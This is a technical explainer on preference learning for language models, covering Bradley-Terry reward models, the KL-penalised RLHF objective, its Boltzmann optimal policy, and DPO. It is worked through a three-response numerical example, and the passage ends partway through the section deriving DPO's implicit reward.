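# Learning a reward model or learning a policy from preferences, and what a fitted Boltzmann policy imitates

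## Learning from comparisons through a reward model or a policy

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For each prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y, written π(y|x). This makes it a policy in the sense of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Training on text alone gives high probability to whatever is common in text, which is often not what users want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. It is useful for a model to contain the information that people believe it, but nobody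 wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

Comparisons are a common remedy. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developer stores the prompt x, the chosen or "winning" response y_w, and the rejected or "losing" response y_l as a triple (x, y_w, y_l). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numerical grades. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as grades on synthetic tasks, even though grades would seem to carry more information.

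In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses such triples to fit a reward model, a network that gives each prompt-response pair a single score r(x,y), and then trains the policy to produce responses that score highly. The developer can also fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). There is some dispute about how similar the two methods are and what a policy fitted to comparisons has learned.

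### From choices to scores

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the annotator's rewards for them are 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy π_ref, the model before preference training, most often produces A, the response with the lowest reward.

| Response | Reward r | Probability under π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 |

Annotators supply choices, not rewards, so a developer needs an assumption about how rewards show up in choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it an annotator prefers y to y' with probability

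P(y preferred to y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives one half, and large differences give values near 0 or 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

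In the example, C and B differ by 1, as do B and A, so the annotator picks C over B with probability 0.731 and B over A with the same probability. C and A differ by 2, so the annotator picks C over A with probability 0.881, and picks A in about one comparison in eight. How often the annotator picks the worse response reveals how far apart the responses are. If the annotator always picked the better one, the comparisons would reveal only the order of the three responses.

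However, the comparisons don't determine the rewards' absolute level. If the three rewards were 10, 11 and 12, every difference would stay the same, and so would every choice probability. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescale their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

To fit a reward model, a developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimising, on average over the dataset, the loss

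−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

With the rewards 0, 1 and 2, a record in which C beat A has a loss of −log 0.881, or 0.127, and a record in which A beat C has a loss of 2.127. The slope of the loss for each record is equal in size to the probability that the current scores gave to the option the annotator rejected. A record that the scores already predict well therefore changes them little, while a record they predict poorly changes them a lot. If C beats A in 88.1 per cent of a large number of comparisons, the many small changes in favour of C and the few large changes in favour of A cancel when the scores differ by 2.

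The reward model is often a copy of a language model with an extra linear layer on top that outputs a single number. Ziegler and colleagues showed their annotators four responses at a time and extended the formula so that the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four rewards. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

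### From scores to a policy

Once there is a reward model, the obvious next step is to train the policy for the highest expected score. In the example this would yield a policy that always answers C. With a real reward model the same step is risky, since the scores are estimates and are most trustworthy on responses like those that annotators compared. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

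E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation E runs over prompts from the dataset and responses drawn from π, and β is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

This is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the response's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref (natural logarithms throughout). It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. It can grow without limit when π puts weight on responses that are extremely rare under π_ref. It is not symmetric, because the average is over responses from π. A response that π never produces contributes nothing, however common it is under π_ref.

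With β = 1, the reference policy in the example has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 and no penalty, so its objective value is 0.7. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference policy is log(1/0.2), or 1.609, which leaves 0.391. At this β, always giving the best response is worse than not training at all. At β = 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.161, so the same policy has an objective value of 1.839 and beats the reference policy. The best policy at β = 1 lies between these two. It has a closed form, in which each reference probability is multiplied by exp(r(x,y)/β) and the results are rescaled to add to one.

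Ziegler and colleagues, who took the penalty from earlier work on sequence generation, give several reasons for it. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid and preserves some variety in the output. In their experiments on writing style, it also helped define the task, because the annotators judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. So π_ref sometimes provides information about what a good response is, in addition to limiting how far the policy moves from it.

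In practice, finding the best policy requires reinforcement learning. The policy outputs a string of discrete tokens, so a developer cannot directly differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy in small steps towards those that scored well.

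### Where the score is kept

The Bradley-Terry model needs a score for each response but does not specify where the score comes from. It can come from a reward model, which is a network that takes the prompt and the response as input and outputs a number. A policy can also provide the score, because it already assigns a probability to every response.

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a simple version of this idea to trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that correspond to a language model's responses. The probability that an annotator prefers one trajectory to another is the first trajectory's likelihood under the policy π, raised to a power α, divided by the sum of both likelihoods raised to that power. This is the Bradley-Terry model with α log π as the reward. In the example, with α = 1 and the untrained reference policy as π,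 the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A to C is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.714. The actual probability is 0.119, so training would shift probability from A to C until the prediction matched. DPO works similarly, but its reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's.

A reward model can raise the score of C without changing the scores of A and B, but a policy's probabilities must add to one, so it can make C more probable only by making something else less probable.

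RLHF also leaves the developer with two networks, a reward model and a policy, whereas a direct fit leaves only a policy. With DPO, computing a score from that policy requires the reference policy as well. A policy can generate responses immediately, but a reward model can only grade them, so RLHF needs a second stage to train a policy. Rafailov and colleagues point to the compute this stage takes, since it involves training several language models and sampling from the policy throughout. However, a reward model can grade the output of any policy, including one that did not exist when the annotators did their work, and a developer can use it to train a new policy with a different β or a different starting model, though its scores may not be reliable for those uses.

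### The history before 2023

The choice between learning a reward model and learning a policy predates instruction-following language models. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) sorted existing algorithms by what they learn from an expert's preferences: a policy, a model of the preference relation, or a utility function, which gives behaviour a numerical score.

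*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes an algorithm that learns a policy from preferences without first learning a reward. The algorithm showed an expert two short trajectories from the same starting state and asked which was better. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the trajectory closer to what that policy would have done. From the answers, they computed a probability distribution over the target policy's parameters. Each policy chose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score, but the model predicted the expert's choices from the distance between trajectories, not from this score. The method worked on four standard control problems, but the "expert" was a program that answered according to the same model, so the experiments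 provide little evidence about human annotators. Wirth and colleagues add that a sensible measure of distance is hard to define in many domains. They describe another way to learn policies directly, which ranks candidate policies by comparing their trajectories. It needs no distance measure, but it cannot reuse old preferences because each new pair of policies needs new comparisons.

*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012) is cited as an example of learning the preference relation. It trains classifiers to predict which of two actions is better in a given state, and the policy takes the action that is predicted to be better in the most comparisons.

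Wirth and colleagues note in their survey that a learned utility function can evaluate new trajectories without further questions to the expert, but errors in the estimated utility may carry over into the policy. They add that it is generally unclear how the loss on the utility function relates to the loss on the policy, since a policy has to act in an environment and a utility function does not. A utility function that fits the comparisons well therefore does not necessarily lead to a policy that fits them well.

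Christiano and colleagues made learning through a reward model work at scale. They trained a deep network on human choices between video clips one to two seconds long, while training a policy to maximise the reward the network predicted. Their one change to the Bradley-Terry model was to assume a 10 per cent chance that the annotator answers at random. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks they tried. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they had no reward function.

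Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, with GPT-2 as the policy and a KL penalty in the objective. After training on 5,000 comparisons for a style task, the model produced continuations that annotators preferred to the untrained model's 86 per cent of the time. Summarisation went less well, because after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. The researchers suspected that some annotators had been checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model may have accurately learned what the annotators rewarded, which differed somewhat from what the researchers wanted.

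*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for using a reward model to train general assistants. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by annotators, fitted a reward model to rankings of its outputs on about 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy against that reward model with PPO. Annotators preferred the outputs of the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full GPT-3. The paper states that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the annotators and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

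By 2022, most people working on language models learned from preferences by fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. The next year, DPO returned to the older option of learning a policy directly from preferences. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the many models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, sort the variants into a taxonomy with four branches.

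Researchers agree less on what such a policy has learned. One view is that fitting the policy is fitting a reward model, because the policy and its reference policy together determine a reward up to a constant for each prompt. Another is that the policy imitates the distribution over responses that the annotator is assumed to follow when choosing, and that a reward is an optional way of describing that distribution. A third is that a reward is worth learning separately, before any policy, because learning a reward first and fitting a policy directly give different results when the models are imperfect and the data are limited.

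## The optimal policy as an energy-based model

All three views start from the same formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective. The formula has the form of an energy-based model, a kind of probability model that machine learning took over from statistical physics. An energy-based model gives every possible object z a number E(z), its energy, and makes objects with low energy probable:

p(z) = exp(−E(z))/Z, where Z = Σ_z exp(−E(z)).

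The partition function Z makes the probabilities add to one. Almost any function can serve as the energy, so the model is flexible, but Z is a sum over every possible object. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes it as often unknown and intractable. The ratio of two probabilities is easier to compute because Z cancels: p(z)/p(z') = exp(E(z') − E(z)).

If a reasonable distribution p_0 is already available, the model can take the form p(z) = p_0(z) exp(−E(z))/Z, and the energy only has to describe how p differs from p_0. Dai and Du call this a residual energy-based model. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the optimal policy for preference training has this form. The reference policy serves as p_0, and the energy of a response is its negative reward divided by β.

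### Deriving the optimal policy

Take a single prompt x. Written out as a sum, the RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r(x,y) = β log exp(r(x,y)/β). This gives

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] ).

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets do not add to one. Their total is

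Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

and dividing each of them by this total yields a proper distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The bracket therefore equals Z(x) π*(y|x). Putting this into the objective and splitting the logarithm gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if π = π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and its objective value is β log Z(x). Training for reward under a KL penalty is therefore the same task as matching π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof for sequences of states, notes that it is mathematically the same as the proof that justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating probability distributions.

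The proof assumes that β is positive and Z(x) is finite. It also assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses for each prompt, which may not be true of a network with a limited policy class. If π_ref gives a response zero probability, so does π*, whatever the reward.

In the three-response example with β = 1, the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are multiplied by e^0, e^1 and e^2. The products are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to Z = 2.793, so π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The expected reward of this policy is 1.350 and its divergence from π_ref is 0.323. The objective value is 1.350 − 0.323 = 1.027, which is log 2.793. The identity also accounts for the two policies whose values were worked out earlier:

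| Policy (β = 1) | KL(π ‖ π*) | Objective value, 1.027 − KL(π ‖ π*) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.327 | 0.700 |
| Always C | 0.637 | 0.391 |
| π* | 0 | 1.027 |

Always answering C is worse than not training because it is further from π* than the reference policy is.

A smaller β makes departures from π_ref cheaper, so the optimal policy moves more of its weight to C.

| β | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | Expected reward | KL(π* ‖ π_ref) | β log Z |
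|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 | 1.306 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 1.839 |

In physics, β would be the temperature. At high temperature, differences in energy have little effect on which state the system is in, and at low temperature it settles into the state with the lowest energy. −β log Z(x) corresponds to the free energy, which combines the average energy with a term for how spread out the system is. Here β log Z(x) is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π_ref. It is a soft maximum of the reward. As β grows, it approaches the average reward under the reference policy, 0.7 in the example, and as β shrinks, it approaches the highest reward, 2. In reinforcement learning, it is called the soft value of the prompt.

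Tan and Hong stress that the Boltzmann form comes from the objective, not from an algorithm such as PPO or DPO. The form depends on the penalty. Dai and Du show that with a different divergence the optimum is usually not exponential in the reward, and some divergences produce optima with heavier tails or with zero probability for part of the range.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the closed form as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(x,y)/β) is the evidence the reward provides for each response, and π* is the posterior. Their proof sets β = 1 and defines an event O, "the output is optimal", which has probability exp(r) given the output. Rewards must therefore never be positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

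In the example, subtracting 2 from every reward satisfies the requirement. It leaves π* unchanged, because it multiplies every term of Z by the same factor. The probabilities of O given A, B and C are then 0.135, 0.368 and 1. A response drawn from π_ref satisfies O with probability 0.5 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.378. By Bayes' rule, the probability of C given O is 0.2/0.378, or 0.529, as before. Halving β squares each of the three likelihoods, which has the same effect as receiving the evidence twice.

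The event O is easy to interpret in Korbak and colleagues' example, where the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. There, π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With a reward fitted to comparisons, O is more of a formal device. Comparisons don't fix the level of the reward, so subtracting 2 or 20 from it is equally legitimate, and the probability of O has no meaning of its own.

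On this reading, RLHF is variational inference. The posterior is too complicated to compute directly, so the developer searches among the policies a network can express for the one closest to it. Korbak and colleagues argue that one advantage of this view is that it explains the purpose of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring response. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for a task such as summarisation, where a single best output might seem enough, because it also measures the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor.

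The other advantage is that a developer can choose the target separately from the method of reaching it. A developer who wants a chatbot that never swears can multiply π_ref by 1 for clean texts and by 0 for the rest, which defines a target without a reward model. The developer can then train the model to approximate the target, or leave the weights unchanged and discard every sample that contains a swear word. If the result is bad, either the target or the approximation was wrong, and each problem needs a different fix.

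Korbak and colleagues go on to suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without the penalty, while a method that isn't reinforcement learning, and that minimises a different divergence from a target, gives comparable results. From this they infer that matching the target explains the results. Their argument depends mostly on the second observation. The identity alone can't settle the matter, because it equates the two descriptions.

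According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often changes little in practice compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a given distance from the reference model. At the same distance, training with the penalty achieved a higher score from the reward model but no more true reward. If a developer stops training early, the resulting policy need not be the Boltzmann policy for any β, so the closed form describes the policy that training moves toward, which may differ from the one it produces.

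Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not yet explain the empirical finding that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference model. The closed form does produce this relation for small departures from the reference model. If v is the variance of the reward under π_ref, the gain in expected reward is approximately √(2v KL(π* ‖ π_ref)). In the example, v is 0.61. At β = 1, the approximation gives a gain of 0.63, and the actual gain is 0.65. But this result is for exact Boltzmann policies and does not explain why a partly trained network should resemble one.

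### Scoring and sampling

A reward model and a reference policy together determine π*, but they do not provide a practical way to sample from it. A developer can compute π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) for any response with one pass through each network. Turning that number into a probability requires dividing it by Z(x), the sum of the same expression over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible responses of twenty tokens, so nobody can compute the sum term by term.

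Z(x) is also the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses from the reference policy, so it can be estimated from samples, but this works badly when β is small and good responses are rare. At β = 0.1, a response with reward 2 that π_ref produces once in a million times contributes about 485 to Z(x), while all the responses with reward 0 together contribute at most 1. A thousand samples would almost certainly miss the response that makes up nearly all of Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues say that the closed form, though well known, had been hard to use because estimating Z(x) takes so much computation.

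Rejection sampling avoids computing Z(x). The developer draws a response from π_ref and keeps it with probability exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The kept responses follow π* exactly. In the example with β = 1, the developer keeps A, B and C with probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1, the same as the likelihoods in the Bayesian reading, and so keeps 37.8 per cent of all draws. At β = 0.5 the share is 25 per cent. If a language model rarely produces good responses, the share can be tiny. The method also needs a usable upper bound on the reward.

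An autoregressive policy, which generates one token at a time, has the opposite properties. The network's output layer makes the next-token probabilities add to one at every step, so the probabilities of complete responses also add to one (provided that the model always stops eventually). Sampling takes one pass per token. The policy never needs Z(x), but raising the probability of one response lowers the total left for the others. If the reward of C rises from 2 to 3, the optimal policy at β = 1 moves from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to (0.094, 0.153, 0.753), so A and B lose nearly half of their probability although their rewards have not changed. The ratio between A and B stays the same. Training a network to raise the probability of C may change that ratio, because the responses share parameters.

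In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) trained an ordinary autoregressive model on strings of thirty binary digits, which were random except that every string contained a fixed motif. They multiplied the model's probabilities by an exponential score built from a few features, one of which recorded whether the motif was present. The product is a residual energy-based model, and they trained a new autoregressive model to match it. With 500 training strings, the new model's cross-entropy on test strings (a measure of prediction error) was on average 24 per cent lower than the original model's, and the new model produced the motif more than 200 times as often. With 20,000 strings, the two models were practically the same.

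Evidently an autoregressive model could express the rule but could not learn it from 500 examples, while a model that scores the whole string could learn it quickly. The researchers supplied the relevant feature themselves, which favoured the scoring model, so the result does not show that a neural reward model would have a similar advantage on text.

Parshakova and colleagues also distinguish finding the policy with the highest expected score, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, from finding the policy closest to the distribution that the score defines, which was their goal. The highest-scoring policy would concentrate on a few strings. Adding a KL penalty turns the first task into a version of the second, but with a different measure of closeness. Their measure averages over samples from the target distribution, while the one in RLHF averages over samples from the policy. If the policy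 can match the target exactly, both measures give the same solution.

### Comparisons and contrastive training

Taking logarithms in the closed form and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. These are the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by log Z. Since Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both responses in a comparison and disappears from the difference:

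r(x,y) − r(x,y') = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)).

For C and A this is 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, as it should be. The Bradley-Terry model needs only such differences, so the annotator's choice probabilities are a function of the two policies. Replacing π* by the policy in training, π, and using the same loss as for a reward model gives the DPO loss,

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

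The quantity that made the closed form impractical has gone, and the developer has not had to estimate it.

Researchers who train energy-based models had met the same obstacle and removed it in a similar way. The direct approach, maximum likelihood, looks for the energy function that makes the observed data most probable. As Dai and Du explain, each step lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples from the current model. Raising the energy of samples takes the most computation, because it requires fresh samples from an unnormalised model at every step. Noise contrastive estimation replaces these samples with draws from a fixed noise distribution and turns learning into classification. In the ranking version, the model is trained to identify one real data point among several noise samples. The partition function appears in every term of the resulting probability and cancels.

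With a single noise sample, the probability that y is the real one and y' the noise is

σ( log(p(y)/p_n(y)) − log(p(y')/p_n(y')) ),

where p is the model and p_n the noise distribution. If the policy is the model and the reference policy is the noise, this is the expression inside the DPO loss at β = 1. Suppose that someone draws one response from π* and another from π_ref, shuffles them, and happens to have drawn A and C. The probability that C came from π* is 0.529 × 0.5/(0.529 × 0.5 + 0.179 × 0.2), or 0.881. This is also the probability that the annotator prefers C to A. So an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model chooses like an ideal judge who is trying to tell the output of π* from the output of the reference policy.

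In noise contrastive estimation, however, the positive example is a real sample from the distribution that the model should learn. In preference learning, both responses usually come from the reference policy or a similar one. The dataset contains no samples from the target policy π*, and the information about it comes from the annotator's labels.

Another version of noise contrastive estimation treats log Z as an extra parameter and learns it along with the energy. Dai and Du note that this is awkward for conditional models, since each input has its own partition function and would need its own constant. If the inputs are prompts, every prompt would need one. The ranking version avoids this but never learns Z. This matters little for DPO because the policy is already normalised, so only the reward's constant offset for each prompt remains unknown.

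The DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues shows that each record raises the log probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, the same push and pull as in energy-based training. It also shows that poorly predicted records count for more, as they do for a reward model. In the paper's experiments, a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. Dai and Du's advice on choosing noise also applies here. They recommend noise that resembles the data, because a classifier learns little about the data if it can easily tell the two apart. Likewise, comparing a good answer with gibberish would teach a policy very little after the first few records.

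### From whole responses to tokens

So far we have treated each response as a single object, but a language model generates it one token at a time, from first to last. PPO works at the token level. Its usual implementation applies the KL penalty at every token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. DPO's original derivation treats the whole response as one choice, but *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reworks it token by token.

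Let s stand for a prompt together with the tokens written so far, and a for the next token. Two functions describe how good a position is. The soft Q function, Q(s,a), scores the choice of a in position s, and the soft value, V(s), scores the position itself. With a reward that arrives only at the end of the response, they satisfy

Q(s,a) = β log π_ref(a|s) + r(x,y) if a completes the response y,

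Q(s,a) = β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s followed by a) otherwise,

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/β).

These are the soft Bellman equations. An ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a state to the value of the best available action, while the soft version uses the soft maximum over all available actions. The optimal policy picks action a in state s with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β). At the start of the response, V equals β log Z(x). Every prefix has its own partition function, and Z(x) is the one for the empty prefix.

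Suppose that in the example A consists of the single token u, B of v followed by b, and C of v followed by c. The reference policy picks u or v with equal probability, and after v it picks b with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.4. With β = 1:

| Tokens so far | Next token | Probability under π_ref | Reward or soft value after the token | Q | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
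| none | u | 0.5 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.179 |
| none | v | 0.5 | 1.523 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| v | b | 0.6 | 1 | 0.489 | 0.356 |
| v | c | 0.4 | 2 | 1.084 | 0.644 |

Multiplying the step probabilities along each path recovers the probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The soft value after v is 1.523, higher than the average reward of 1.4 that the reference policy would collect from there, because the optimal policy chooses better at the next step.

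The token v has no reward of its own. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.821 only because of what can follow it. A policy that adjusted only the final choice between b and c would still answer A half the time, and its objective value would be 0.762 instead of the optimal 1.027. A policy for a reward on complete responses therefore has to summarize, in its first-token probabilities, every possible continuation weighted by its reward. A reward model doesn't need this summary because it scores the finished response.

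A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. The optimal policy does the same with Q(s,a)/β, so its logits are Q values divided by β, up to a constant for each prefix. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each token-level reward corresponds to exactly one optimal Q function, and each optimal Q function to exactly one reward. They conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q function for some reward. This holds even for a model with random weights, so it gives no information about any particular model. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the corresponding reward may not be smooth or well behaved. Training on preferences has to make that reward agree with the annotators.

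The same equations show where the credit goes. For each token of the optimal policy,

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(next position) − V(s),

where r(s,a) is zero except at the last token. In response C, v receives 0.496 and c receives 0.477. Added along the response, the intermediate soft values cancel and leave r(x,y) − V(x), or 0.973. Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so V(x) cancels just as Z(x) did. Annotators judge only complete responses, yet a policy that fits their judgements exactly also divides the credit among the tokens.

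Rafailov and colleagues looked for this division in a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 dollars and the job to a management position. The per-token scores for the wrong salary and the wrong position stood out, while those for the other tokens changed little. This is a qualitative result from a few examples, and they present it as an early sign.

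Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether searching for the continuation with the highest penalised reward amounts to searching for the most probable one under the optimal policy, as their account implies it should. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations during generation. Keeping five candidates instead of one raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries by 10 to 15 per cent. With more candidates, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpreted the decline as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in a learned reward. This fits their account, but the experiment does not rule out other reasons for the long outputs.

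The correspondence between whole-response scores and next-token probabilities does not require preferences or rewards. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a sequence into the probabilities of its successive tokens. The conference version describes an explicit one-to-one mapping between autoregressive and energy-based models and identifies it as a special case of the soft Bellman equation. The mapping is between functions, so for any energy, some rule for choosing the next token reproduces it exactly. A network may not be able to compute that rule, because the soft value of a prefix is a sum over all of its continuations.

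*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a way to ease the burden by letting the model examine possible continuations before it chooses a token. On several tasks, such models did better than ordinary Transformers with more parameters. On some of these tasks, however, the benefit may have come from the extra computation rather than the continuations, according to the paper.

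## The view that fitting the policy is fitting a reward model

Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. DPO does the same, but it computes the scores from a policy. Each response's score is its implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues argue that these implicit rewards can represent any reward function, up to differences that don't affect comparisons, and that the policy supplying the scores is already the one RLHF would look for in its second stage. On this view, DPO fits a reward model in a form that makes that second stage unnecessary.

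### A change of variables

Solving the closed form for the reward and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss, because Z(x) cancels. With r̂(x,y) for the implicit reward of the policy in training, the loss is

L(π) = −E[log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l))],

where the expectation runs over the records. This is the reward-model loss with r̂ in place of r. The step is a change of variables and involves no approximation. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer whichever variables describe the candidates, just as the best-fitting circle is the same whether one searches over radii or over areas.

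The substitution also works when annotators rank several responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, assumes that the annotator picks a response as the best with probability proportional to exp(r(x,y)), then picks the best of the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The factor containing Z(x) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each probability.

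The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β E[ σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)) ].

The first factor inside the expectation is the record's weight. As with a reward model, this is the probability, under the current scores, of the choice the annotator did not make. Training normally starts from π = π_ref, where every implicit reward is zero, so every record starts with a weight of one half.

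The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from π_ref on the two responses, not on which response is now more probable under the policy. Much of the later criticism of DPO concerns this feature.

### Equivalent rewards

Two rewards r and r' are equivalent if their difference depends on the prompt only:

r(x,y) − r'(x,y) = f(x) for some function f.

The rewards (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) in the example are equivalent because they differ only by a constant. The rewards (0, 2, 4) put the responses in the same order but belong to a different class, because the gaps between them are larger. The constant can differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove two lemmas about equivalent rewards.

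First, equivalent rewards predict the same choices, because f(x) cancels out of every reward difference. In the Plackett-Luce model, adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by exp(f(x)), which cancels.

The second lemma is that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective, since adding f(x) to the reward multiplies Z(x) and each of its terms by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels in the policy.

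The converse of the first lemma also holds. Since σ is strictly increasing, the choice probabilities for all pairs determine all the differences between rewards, and therefore the class. So unlimited comparisons of every pair would reveal only the class of the annotator's reward. By the second lemma, the class is enough for a developer who only wants the optimal policy.

The main theorem is that if β is positive and π_ref gives every response a positive probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. For any reward r in the class, the closed form gives r(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_r is the optimal policy for r. This new reward is in the same class as r because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt.

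Each class contains only one such reward. Suppose the implicit rewards of π and π' differ by f(x). Then π'(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. The probabilities under each policy sum to one, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be zero. Classes of rewards therefore correspond one to one with policies. The number of free quantities also matches in the example, where comparisons can fix two differences among the three rewards and a distribution over three responses has two free numbers.

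The reward that DPO selects from each class is the one whose partition function is already 1:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1.

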